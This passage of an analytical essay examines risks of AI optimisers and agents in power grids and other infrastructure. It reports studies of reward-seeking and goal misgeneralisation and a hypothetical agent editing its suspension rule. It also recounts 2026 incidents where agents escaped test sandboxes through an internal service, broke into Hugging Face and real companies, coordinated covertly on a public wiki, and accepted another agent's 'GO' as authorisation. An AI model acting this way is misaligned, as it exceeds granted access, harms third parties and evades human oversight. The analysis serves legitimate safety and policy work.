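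The team began with an ordinary digital control loop. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error. The model ran inside a simulation of the reactor. The aim was to hold the power steady and smooth out small fluctuations. The reactor's safety systems worked independently throughout and could overrule any command.

PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, while a large commercial reactor produces some 3,000 megawatts, so the test is weak evidence that anyone would let a learning system control a power station. It is better evidence about controlling a reactor remotely. A regulator who thinks of a reactor's controls as equipment inside the building would have to reconsider if the control loop ran through three states, where a slow connection can make a correct command arrive too late.

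### Clouds, mobile networks and markets

The best published figure for an optimiser's share of decisions comes from Autopilot, a Google cloud computing program that decides how much memory and processor time each job may use and how many copies of it should run. In 2020 Google's engineers reported that the jobs Autopilot controlled accounted for over 48 per cent of the computing resources in use across the company's data centres. No person could approve so many small changes. Autopilot can change a job's size but not its purpose, although a job with too little memory can crash.

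AI has also started to write the optimisers. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for placing jobs on machines, which was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule is short, readable code that engineers could examine before they used it, which makes it easier to oversee than a learned controller.

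In other parts of cloud computing, it is harder to tell plans from practice. *Stable, secure, and scalable*, by the consultancy McKinsey, describes "zero-touch recovery", in which systems repair common failures themselves and people deal only with new ones. It describes what the technology can do but does not establish how many companies have adopted it.

Mobile networks have too many radio cells for people to tune by hand, so programs adjust the cells' transmission power, move phones from crowded cells to quieter ones and put cells to sleep at night, within policies that the network's staff set. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for radio networks, divides this work into loops that take from 10 milliseconds to a second and loops that take longer. A person cannot approve anything in the faster loops. Operators usually describe their progress on an industry scale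 of autonomy from 0 to 5, which makes it difficult to work out what share of the changes a person still approves.

Financial firms have handed over the most decisions. A trading program chooses what to buy or sell, at what price and when, often within a fraction of a second, and nobody approves the individual orders. In 2014 the European securities regulator ESMA estimated that high-frequency traders accounted for 24 to 43 per cent of the value of share trading in its sample and 58 to 76 per cent of the orders, depending on the definition. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to set limits on orders in advance and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Owners of large grid batteries use similar software to revise their offers to electricity markets, in Australia as often as every five minutes, so a trading decision can also make a battery charge or discharge.

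### Does most AI only advise?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the first premise is exaggerated. The solvers with the most authority are old, and engineers understand them well. The newer systems, whose behaviour is harder to predict, usually advise or work within narrow limits. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* lists monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support as the main uses of AI in infrastructure, and an operator can ignore the output of all three. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* describes a wider range of uses in the United States, from dashboards to real-time load management, but the newest it lists, groups of AI agents, also support people's decisions.

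On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission also wants to see their AI policies and will compare them with accepted standards. The utilities will then have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

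The known uses in New York mostly support the sceptic's view. Utilities there use AI to predict outages and demand, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data to help manage vegetation. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to identify possible equipment problems early. None of these uses requires a program to change a setting on the grid. The commission still worries about a "growing dependency" on systems that can be brittle, opaque or misconfigured. Its definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the inventories will be much more useful if utilities state which of these each system produces.

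Advice can turn into control without any change to the software. Suppose a program recommends a setting every five minutes and the operator has accepted the last thousand. She will probably accept the next one without much thought, especially if checking it means redoing the calculation. She still formally approves every change, but her approval is no longer much of a safeguard.

Another reply to the sceptic is that today's limits will not last, because people have reasons to widen them. Google, for example, gave its cooling program more authority in order to save work and electricity, without pressure from a rival. By DeepMind's account, data-centre staff found that carrying out the program's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether it could make the savings without them. DeepMind first let the program act on its own within deliberately narrow limits, and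 said it would widen them as the technology matured, to save more energy.

HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* lists competition among the reasons infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than their usual cycle of planning, testing and gradual introduction would allow. Robert Lee similarly writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor its effects on their equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, and independent evidence would help confirm it.

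Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the fullest case that the United States is adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than it can protect against the risks. In *Load-Bearing*, published in December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, they compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and became vulnerable to cyberattacks, which are still a problem. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in during an emergency or reverse course. They also note that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. They want safeguards now because undoing the changes later may cost too much.

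The comparison with the internet fits the reply about widening limits. No utility decided in 1995 to expose its pumps to foreign hackers; the exposure built up through connections that each made sense at the time. Pendleton and colleagues also write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, but the evidence from New York and the research on language models suggest that this is truer of forecasts and inspections than of direct control. Dependence on a forecast can still cause harm. If a utility stops employing people who can predict demand, it will have to trust the program's prediction, whether or not the program can control equipment.

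The sceptic is right about most learning systems today, but the reply is plausible about how they will develop. It is hard to say how fast the limits are widening, because few operators publish what their programs are allowed to change. Narrow limits on each device are also less reassuring when one program controls many devices, as in the battery fleet.

### Rules that cap authority

The British charger regulations set a numerical limit on what a program may do, but very few other rules do. Most require a process instead, such as human oversight or a written policy.

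The EU's AI Act sets the most demanding rules. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The Act does not require a person to approve each action of an infrastructure system. A program that acts every four seconds could therefore comply as long as someone can stop it, even if nobody could react in time to an emergency that lasts one second.

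These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have put them off until 2 December 2027 for this category.

It is also unclear whether the Act would cover the battery program. Guidelines from the European Commission exclude some conventional optimisation software from the definition of AI, so a plain solver might not count. The Act's preamble describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it but that it does not need to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, the Act could cover an alarm that monitors the batteries but not the program that controls them. The program might still qualify, because the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, and a failure that blacks out a region surely does.

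In the United States, the main federal guidance is the document on AI in operational technology that the cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published in December 2025. It advises operators not to let language models make safety decisions, to keep people responsible for safety, to make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails, and to prefer designs that send data out of the control network without opening a permanent way back in. A program that receives data this way can analyse the plant but cannot command it, which is roughly the arrangement at Aligned. The guidance is voluntary, so operators can still give a program more authority.

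Montana has a binding law, the Right to Compute Act of 2025. The original bill would have required a way to shut down an AI system that controls critical infrastructure and return the facility to human control. The version that passed requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The operator has to do this after deploying the system, so the system could be running a facility before the policy exists. Most of the rest of the Act restricts the state's own power to regulate computing.

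## Why an optimiser may act against its owners' wishes

The second premise is that a program with authority over part of a power grid will sometimes act against its owners' wishes. This matters because the program does no harm as long as it does what they want. A few lines of algebra show why the battery program sometimes won't.

### What the battery program minimises

The program plans in five-minute intervals, twelve to the hour. Write *pₜ* for the price of electricity in interval *t*, and *xₜ* for the power at which a battery charges, in kilowatts, with a negative number meaning that it discharges. The battery then buys *xₜ*/12 kilowatt-hours in that interval. Write *sₜ* for the energy it holds afterwards. For each battery, the problem is:

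minimise the sum over all intervals of *pₜ* × *xₜ*/12

subject to −5 ≤ *xₜ* ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ *sₜ* ≤ 10

Whatever else the household uses adds the same amount to the bill under every plan, so the program can ignore it.

Suppose electricity costs 40 cents a kilowatt-hour from six to eight in the evening and 10 cents from eight to ten, whether a home is buying or selling. Each home's battery is full at six and must be full again at ten. Every kilowatt-hour it sells before eight and buys back afterwards saves 30 cents, so selling as much as possible saves the most. A 5-kilowatt battery can sell at most 10 kilowatt-hours in two hours, and only by running at full power the whole time. Buying them back by ten also takes two hours at full power. The cheapest plan is therefore to discharge every battery at full power until eight and then charge it at full power until ten, which saves each home $3 and the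 fleet's customers $600,000 in total.

The result does not depend on these particular prices. The bill is a straight-line function of power, so if a little more discharging saves money, a lot more saves a lot more, until the battery reaches a limit. With prices that vary all day, the solver in effect works out a cut-off. The battery discharges flat out when the price is above the cut-off and charges flat out when it is below, and anything in between is rarely best unless the battery is about to fill up or run empty. Every home has the same battery and faces the same prices, so the cut-off is the same everywhere. The program is solving one problem 200,000 times and getting one answer. (In a real fleet some batteries would be fuller than others, which would blur the switch a little.)

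The objective does not include grid frequency, so the solver ranks a safe plan no higher than an equally cheap one that would black out the region. If the safe plan costs a cent more, the solver chooses the other.

### Adding a limit

The obvious repair is to limit how fast the fleet may change. Say that its total power may move by at most 200 megawatts from one interval to the next, which is 1 kilowatt per battery:

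−1 ≤ *xₜ₊₁* − *xₜ* ≤ 1

This calculation ignores how the fleet starts at six and stops at ten. In the new cheapest plan, the batteries begin to reduce their output at 7:35, go from selling to buying at eight, and reach their full charging rate at 8:25. Each one now trades 8.96 kilowatt-hours instead of 10 and saves $2.69 instead of $3. Across the fleet, the limit costs customers $62,500 for the evening, about a tenth of their savings, but it reduces the largest sudden change in the fleet's power from 2,000 megawatts to 200.

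That repair is easy, but the details matter. Suppose the company uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit, adding 10 cents to the objective for every kilowatt by which a battery changes its power. Going from full discharge to full charge is a change of 10 kilowatts, so it costs $1 whether the battery does it in one step or in ten. The plan still gains $3, so the batteries all switch at eight as before. A penalty above 30 cents would stop them trading at all, and no level would spread the change out. A penalty on the square of each change would spread it out, because one step of 10 counts as 100 while ten steps of 1 count as only 10. Someone who tested the 10-cent penalty only by checking that the program ran and the bills fell would wrongly think the problem was solved.

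Even the proper limit protects only against the problems its author had in mind. If ten companies of this size each followed it, together they could still move 2,000 megawatts in one interval. It also doesn't protect the transformer at the end of a street where every house starts charging, since that is a different side effect and needs a different constraint. And because the limit is part of the program, someone can remove it by editing the program. Enforcing a limit from outside avoids that weakness.

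Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues from omissions of this kind that AI doing exactly what people ask is more dangerous than AI that rebels. The battery example supports the idea that such omissions can cause harm, but not that this is more dangerous than rebellion. The commentary also cites real-world cases, including a stock-market crash and YouTube's recommendations, but gives no evidence that the systems involved were carrying out their objectives perfectly. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises a similar worry about language models, which usually favour protecting living things when the choice is obvious. However, a quota, or an instruction to treat one metric as the only objective, may lead the same model to destroy an ecosystem that nobody mentioned.

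### Good measures that go bad

The company could also get into trouble with a measure that covered everything important when people chose it. Suppose the grid operator pays homes to cut demand on evenings when the grid is strained. It cannot observe how much a home would have used otherwise, so it compares the home's use between 7 and 8 pm with its average for that hour over the previous five days. That average is a reasonable estimate for ordinary homes.

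A home that normally uses 1 kilowatt-hour in that hour can charge its battery at 5 kilowatts on five quiet evenings, which raises its average to 6. On the sixth evening the battery does nothing, the home uses its usual 1 kilowatt-hour, and the company collects payment for a cut of 5 kilowatt-hours. Across the fleet, the company is paid for a 1,000-megawatt reduction that never took place. If the program's objective includes the payment, and the payment is large enough to cover the extra cost of charging at that hour, a solver will find this plan without anyone at the company having thought of it.

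One reason an optimiser may act against its owners' wishes is Goodhart's law, which *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wiener gave an example in 1960. Nobody can train a war-fighting machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

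### Right answers to the wrong problem

A program can also have the right objective and constraints and still go wrong because its model of the world is false or out of date. The battery program is built on the assumption that its orders don't affect prices, which was reasonable when the company had a hundred customers. The company now has 200,000 customers and the same software. The program's switch at eight o'clock adds 2,000 megawatts of demand, so the grid operator has to call on more expensive plants, and the price for the next interval rises. If it rises above the cut-off, the program orders the whole fleet to discharge again, the price drops, and five minutes later the program reverses once more. Each order would be correct if the fleet were too small to affect the price.

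Language models can be mistaken about their surroundings too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

Whether a false belief explains all of that behaviour is disputed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. An owner can correct a wrong setting in an afternoon but may have to retrain the model to correct a wrong goal. The misconfiguration cannot explain a later case, in which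 Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on during a test. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Learning controllers on simulated grids

When engineers give a solver a hard limit, any solution it returns will respect that limit, at least in theory. A controller that learns by trial and error has no such guarantee. It has to be able to make mistakes during training, and it learns little about how to improve if every mistake simply counts as a failure. Designers therefore often replace the limit with a penalty, which discourages the controller from breaking the limit but doesn't prevent it, as the batteries showed.

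Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*. Their controllers rerouted power every five minutes by switching lines and regrouping the connections inside substations. The tests used two simulated grids, one with 36 connection points and 59 lines, the other with 118 connection points and 186 lines. One version of the controller learned only from a score for efficient operation. Another also had a running estimate of how often its actions would overload lines or push voltages out of range, and was penalised during training whenever the estimate exceeded a threshold. A language model assisted both versions during training.

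| | Small grid, no safety term | Small grid, safety term | Large grid, no safety term | Large grid, safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with an overloaded line | 1.38% | 1.50% | 0.85% | 0.49% |
| Time with a voltage out of range | 2.46% | 3.67% | 6.79% | 3.11% |
| Average time before the grid failed or the test ended | 52 hours | 57 hours | 16 hours | 23 hours |

The safety term roughly halved both kinds of violation on the large grid. On the small grid, the controller kept the power on slightly longer but broke the limits more often than before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small grid offers fewer possible actions and that the safety term sometimes penalised reasonable ones too heavily. An operator could not have assumed that adding a safety term would make the controller safer without testing it on the grid in question.

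The best design used a language model during training to propose corrections to the controller's worst moves, and a simulator checked each correction. On the large grid, it cut overloads to 0.42 per cent of the time and voltage violations to 1.73 per cent, and the grid lasted about 30 hours on average. The test scenarios were difficult ones in which a grid with no controller often collapses, so these figures do not predict how long a real grid would survive. But the controller still broke voltage limits after this training, so it needs something else to catch its errors.

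The study also contains a small case of Goodhart's law, in which ranking controllers by overloads alone would have favoured the one that kept the grid running for the shortest time. This rival controller learned from corrective moves chosen for how well they relieved overloads in the next step. On the small grid, it had the lowest overload rate of any controller, 0.45 per cent, but the grid survived for only about 43 hours.

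### Language models asked to hold something steady

Much of infrastructure control involves keeping a quantity near a setpoint, where too much is as bad as too little. Some researchers expected language models to be safer at this than trial-and-error learners, because language models learn mainly by predicting text rather than by maximising a score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this on two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

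The basic task resembled the water tank from the first section. A level drifted up and down at random around a target of 100, and at each of 100 steps the model chose how much to add. It gained one point per unit added, but when the level was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of the full distance. Both models mostly managed this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose then gave them two independent levels to hold at once, and in some of the ten runs per model, the model failed to hold both.

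In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for 41 steps. It then began adding to the second level when that level was already too high, and the level ended 227 units above its target. In another run, it raised its additions by five units at a time until it was adding 325 in a single step, with the level almost 11,000 above the target. That step gained 325 points and lost about 110,000. Both numbers were available to the model, because the experiment reported every reward separately and kept the full history in its context. The model was therefore not gaming a badly chosen measure, since the additions brought no net gain.

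Another task had no upper target but gave diminishing returns, so the best policy was to split ten units evenly between two totals at each step. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units sensibly at first, then drifted, and from the eleventh step put all ten into one total, ending with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. An explicit hint about balance reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations without choosing between them. The models may have been copying their own recent answers instead of responding to the situation. Or training may have rewarded a simple weighted sum of goals, which is often maximised by pursuing one goal to the limit and dropping the rest. In that case, the models would have learned the same kind of linear arithmetic that was written into the battery program.

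The evidence is limited because the paper shows selected runs without an overall failure rate, and both models were small when it came out and are now badly out of date. A test from the same year suggests that stronger models did better. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of identical models shared a simulated fishery for twelve months. GPT-4o mini and several other weak models usually took more than 70 per cent of the fish at the first harvest and soon ran out, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 maintained the stock all year. Twelve decisions is a short test, though, and the run in which GPT-4o mini behaved well for 41 steps would have passed it. An operator considering giving a language model a control loop would want to watch it for thousands of steps, on the exact model and task, and should ask why a simple controller could not do the job.

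### Pleasing the grader

A developer cannot write down everything a language model should do, so part of its training relies on a grader, an automated process that scores its answers. The model may learn to pursue a high score instead of what the developer meant. Nobody can tell the difference by watching the model while both aims lead to the same behaviour. For example, a grid controller that keeps power lines within their limits looks the same as one that keeps the grader's readings within those limits, until a sensor fails and the readings become wrong.

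In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish reward-seeking from following developers' wishes. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. A model that follows its developers' wishes should do what the leaders prefer in both cases.

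Both copies then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded finishing broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded honesty. The gap was smaller earlier in training, when the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

The late model broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents. The 9 per cent figure is more informative because it shows that the model could keep a promise, and did so when it had learned that honesty scored well. This would help a developer with a perfect grader. With any other grader, good behaviour extends only to the situations the grader covers, and an emergency on a power grid is unlike most training tasks.

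Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with preferences that have no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while their preferences among users, company leaders and a made-up EU law changed much less. To check the method, they trained models to please one particular party, and the method correctly identified that party on short programming tasks. They did not test OpenAI's released version of o3, and all the tasks were in coding, where training pushes hard for high scores, so the study does not establish how often models in use behave this way. It shows that ordinary training for capability can produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions, and that more of that training can make this behaviour worse.

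### Useful sub-goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine has to stay switched on to finish its task.

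Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simple example, a program must choose between two branches. One leads only to being off, and the other leads to a choice between two outcomes, A and B. Each of the three outcomes gets a random value between 0 and 1, to represent a randomly chosen goal. Each is equally likely to be the most valuable, so for two thirds of goals the program does best by avoiding the off branch, although none of these goals includes survival. For any goal that favours being off, swapping the values of being off and A gives a goal that favours A, and swapping the values of being off and B gives one that favours B.

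The theorem generalises this symmetry. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and shows that keeping options open is optimal for most goals in environments with the right symmetries. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. The link between power and optimal action is not true by definition, and it sometimes fails. In a counterexample from Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one move keeps three outcomes within reach, while another reaches two of them sooner but rules out the third. The first move gives more power but is best for only a third of goals.

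The theorem does not directly show how real systems will behave, because it concerns optimal behaviour and trained programs are not optimal. It also relies on counting goals, and developers do not pick goals at random. Later work extends the result to some kinds of imperfect decision-maker and, under further assumptions, to learned goals. But *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is sympathetic to these results, says that whether advanced models treat shutdown as something to avoid remains an open question. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not generally optimise their reward.

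Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal case nor the theorems establish a version of the instrumental convergence claim strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partially defends the claim, arguing that it contains an important truth but is likely to predict behaviour mainly when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

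A fleet of batteries seems far from meeting that condition. The battery solver cannot try to stay switched on, because it chooses only charging rates. The argument applies better to an AI agent that maintains the solver. Suppose staff suspend the fleet on evenings when the grid is under strain, which raises bills. An agent whose job is to keep bills low, and whose account can edit the suspension rule, would score better by weakening the rule. It needs no goal beyond low bills to do this, and the company could prevent the problem by denying the account permission to edit the rule. Training the agent not to touch the rule is less reliable because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, punishing the power-seeking that people notice may reward power-seeking that they don't notice.

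For infrastructure today, sub-goals are the least well supported of these reasons for expecting trouble.

### Two replies

An engineer may object that much of the above does not apply to infrastructure programs, which do narrow jobs under long lists of constraints. This objection is strong where it concerns what a program can change. The Texas dispatch program, for example, cannot alter a relay, pursue a sub-goal or please a grader.

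The battery program's objective leaves out the grid because it is so narrow. Dispatch is safer because the organisation that writes its constraints is also responsible for keeping the grid running, and has had decades to find out which ones it had missed. The battery company is responsible to its customers for their bills, and may not know how large a sudden change the grid can take. The engineer's reply is therefore strong for the operators' own solvers but weak for the growing number of programs that others own.

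The other reply concerns the most capable models. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned goals in its models was low. The evaluation group METR broadly agreed, giving this as its best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). This is real evidence against the more dramatic versions of the second premise, and it comes from outsiders who have criticised Anthropic freely. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

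METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment. Its review was also light, based only on Anthropic's own report. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report deals with models up to 15 July 2026 and considers only the most catastrophic outcomes. A blackout lasting a few hours would probably not be severe enough to count.

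Limited capability is a good reason not to expect a catastrophe from AI agents this year, but that reason gets weaker with each new model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days after the first review, covered the separate danger of AI speeding up AI research. It again found the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

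## Whether AI agents can gain access they were not given

The third premise is that an optimiser's effects reach beyond one site. This can happen when a permitted change spreads through connected systems, or when a program enters systems it was not given access to. A solver cannot enter other systems, because it only chooses values for its decision variables. AI agents, however, issue commands, and during 2026 agents from several companies entered computers belonging to third parties.

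### What limits an agent's reach

The agent that maintains the battery company's solver works through an account, and the company's computers check each command against a list of what that account may do. The list might let the agent edit the price forecasts but not send orders to the batteries. These permissions are precise and easy to set up, but they can fail if the software that checks them has a flaw. An agent that comes across an engineer's password also gets the engineer's permissions.

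Utilities normally keep their office computers on a separate network from the operational technology that runs equipment such as pumps, with a few guarded connections between the two. Someone who breaks into a water company's payroll database still has to get through one of those connections to open a valve. Remote management has weakened this separation.

Physical isolation means having no connection at all. If a relay measures the grid's frequency at its own terminals and has no network link, no agent can change its threshold remotely, whatever passwords it has found. Staff can't change it remotely either, so they have to visit the device to update it, and the laptop they bring may introduce a fault or malware.

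AI developers use similar barriers when they test agents. One is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. Developers also give agents instructions, which may say that they have no internet access, but instructions cannot block a connection that exists or stop an agent that ignores them.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret answer called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some started looking for the flags elsewhere.

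The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal service that did. The agents found flaws in that service and reached the internet through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. During the incident, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed in these messages were among the 198 that no model had solved.

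Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained further access to OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

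Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff realised the next day that the alert and the intrusion were connected. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One internal team had seen an agent using the message board and the internet in late May. In early July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the internal service, and security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The agents regained internet access the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

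The harm was small compared with the access. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to clean up after the break-in, while OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents gained nothing, because most had already got the flag by cheating and OpenAI's version of the test required only the flag. They spent days breaking into Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checks whether an agent found the flag in the intended way.

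Agents sometimes noticed that they were going too far. One recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Others read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. The agent that paused is a concern for infrastructure operators that rely on an approval step, because it asked for permission but accepted it from another agent that had no authority to give it.

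### Messages on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents also posted on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. The agents shared answers and discussed ways around their restrictions.

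The OpenAI agents were given a timed web research task, with permission to read the internet but not to write to it, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). Unlike the Hugging Face agents, they therefore did not have to escape onto the internet, but they still found ways to post to it without permission.

Outside researchers found the messages, partly by reconstructing deleted pages, and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI confirmed the incident, which it had not previously disclosed to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The researchers later counted credible signs of agents on 23 more sites. A retired developer who hosts six of the affected wikis told Reuters,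 in a story that Euronext carried, that OpenAI had not contacted them.

The known harm is slight. A nearly abandoned wiki filled up with strangers' notes. The incident matters for infrastructure because operators such as Aligned rely on "read-only" access as a safeguard. This safeguard is strong if the connection can only carry data outwards, but much weaker if the agent has an ordinary connection and only its instructions or tool settings restrict it to reading.

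### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. (The later assessment mentioned in the previous section covers four cases.) In each test, a model had to find a flag by attacking an invented company, and its instructions wrongly described the setting as offline.

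Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company instead. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it identified the system as real at some point, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed. The software sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to gain further access. Earlier in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model searched about 9,000 targets and broke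 into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some intrusions went undiscovered for about three months. The models had used only basic methods and had not exploited any complex flaws.

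Anthropic regards the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and points out that its newest model was the one that stopped. It acknowledges that three cases are too few to establish a trend. The third premise depends less on why the models broke in than on how easily they did so. Security measures that fail to stop an agent acting on a false belief are unlikely to stop one that knows what it is doing.

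Other developers had similar incidents that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that a Meta model breached an outside company during a security test and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left its sandbox to look up answers. In the British government test described earlier, an Anthropic model invented online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

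All of these cases come from tests, and developers had often told the models to attack something and removed their usual safeguards. Ordinary use should produce far fewer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. But customers run many more agents than testers do. Break-ins outside tests may also be harder to find, because developers keep and read the transcripts of tests.

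### The European Commission's response

The Commission has held enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose AI since August 2026, and these incidents are the first real test of those powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Commission's requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

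Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests to the companies and was assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales if it finds a breach of the AI Act.

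The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act on an agent that customers are using, but not on the same agent a month earlier, when its developer has removed its safeguards and is having it attack software.

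Reporting rules have a similar gap. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but an incident in which thousands of agents write on a wiki is not clearly either. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events.

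### Amodei's warning and Misra's reply

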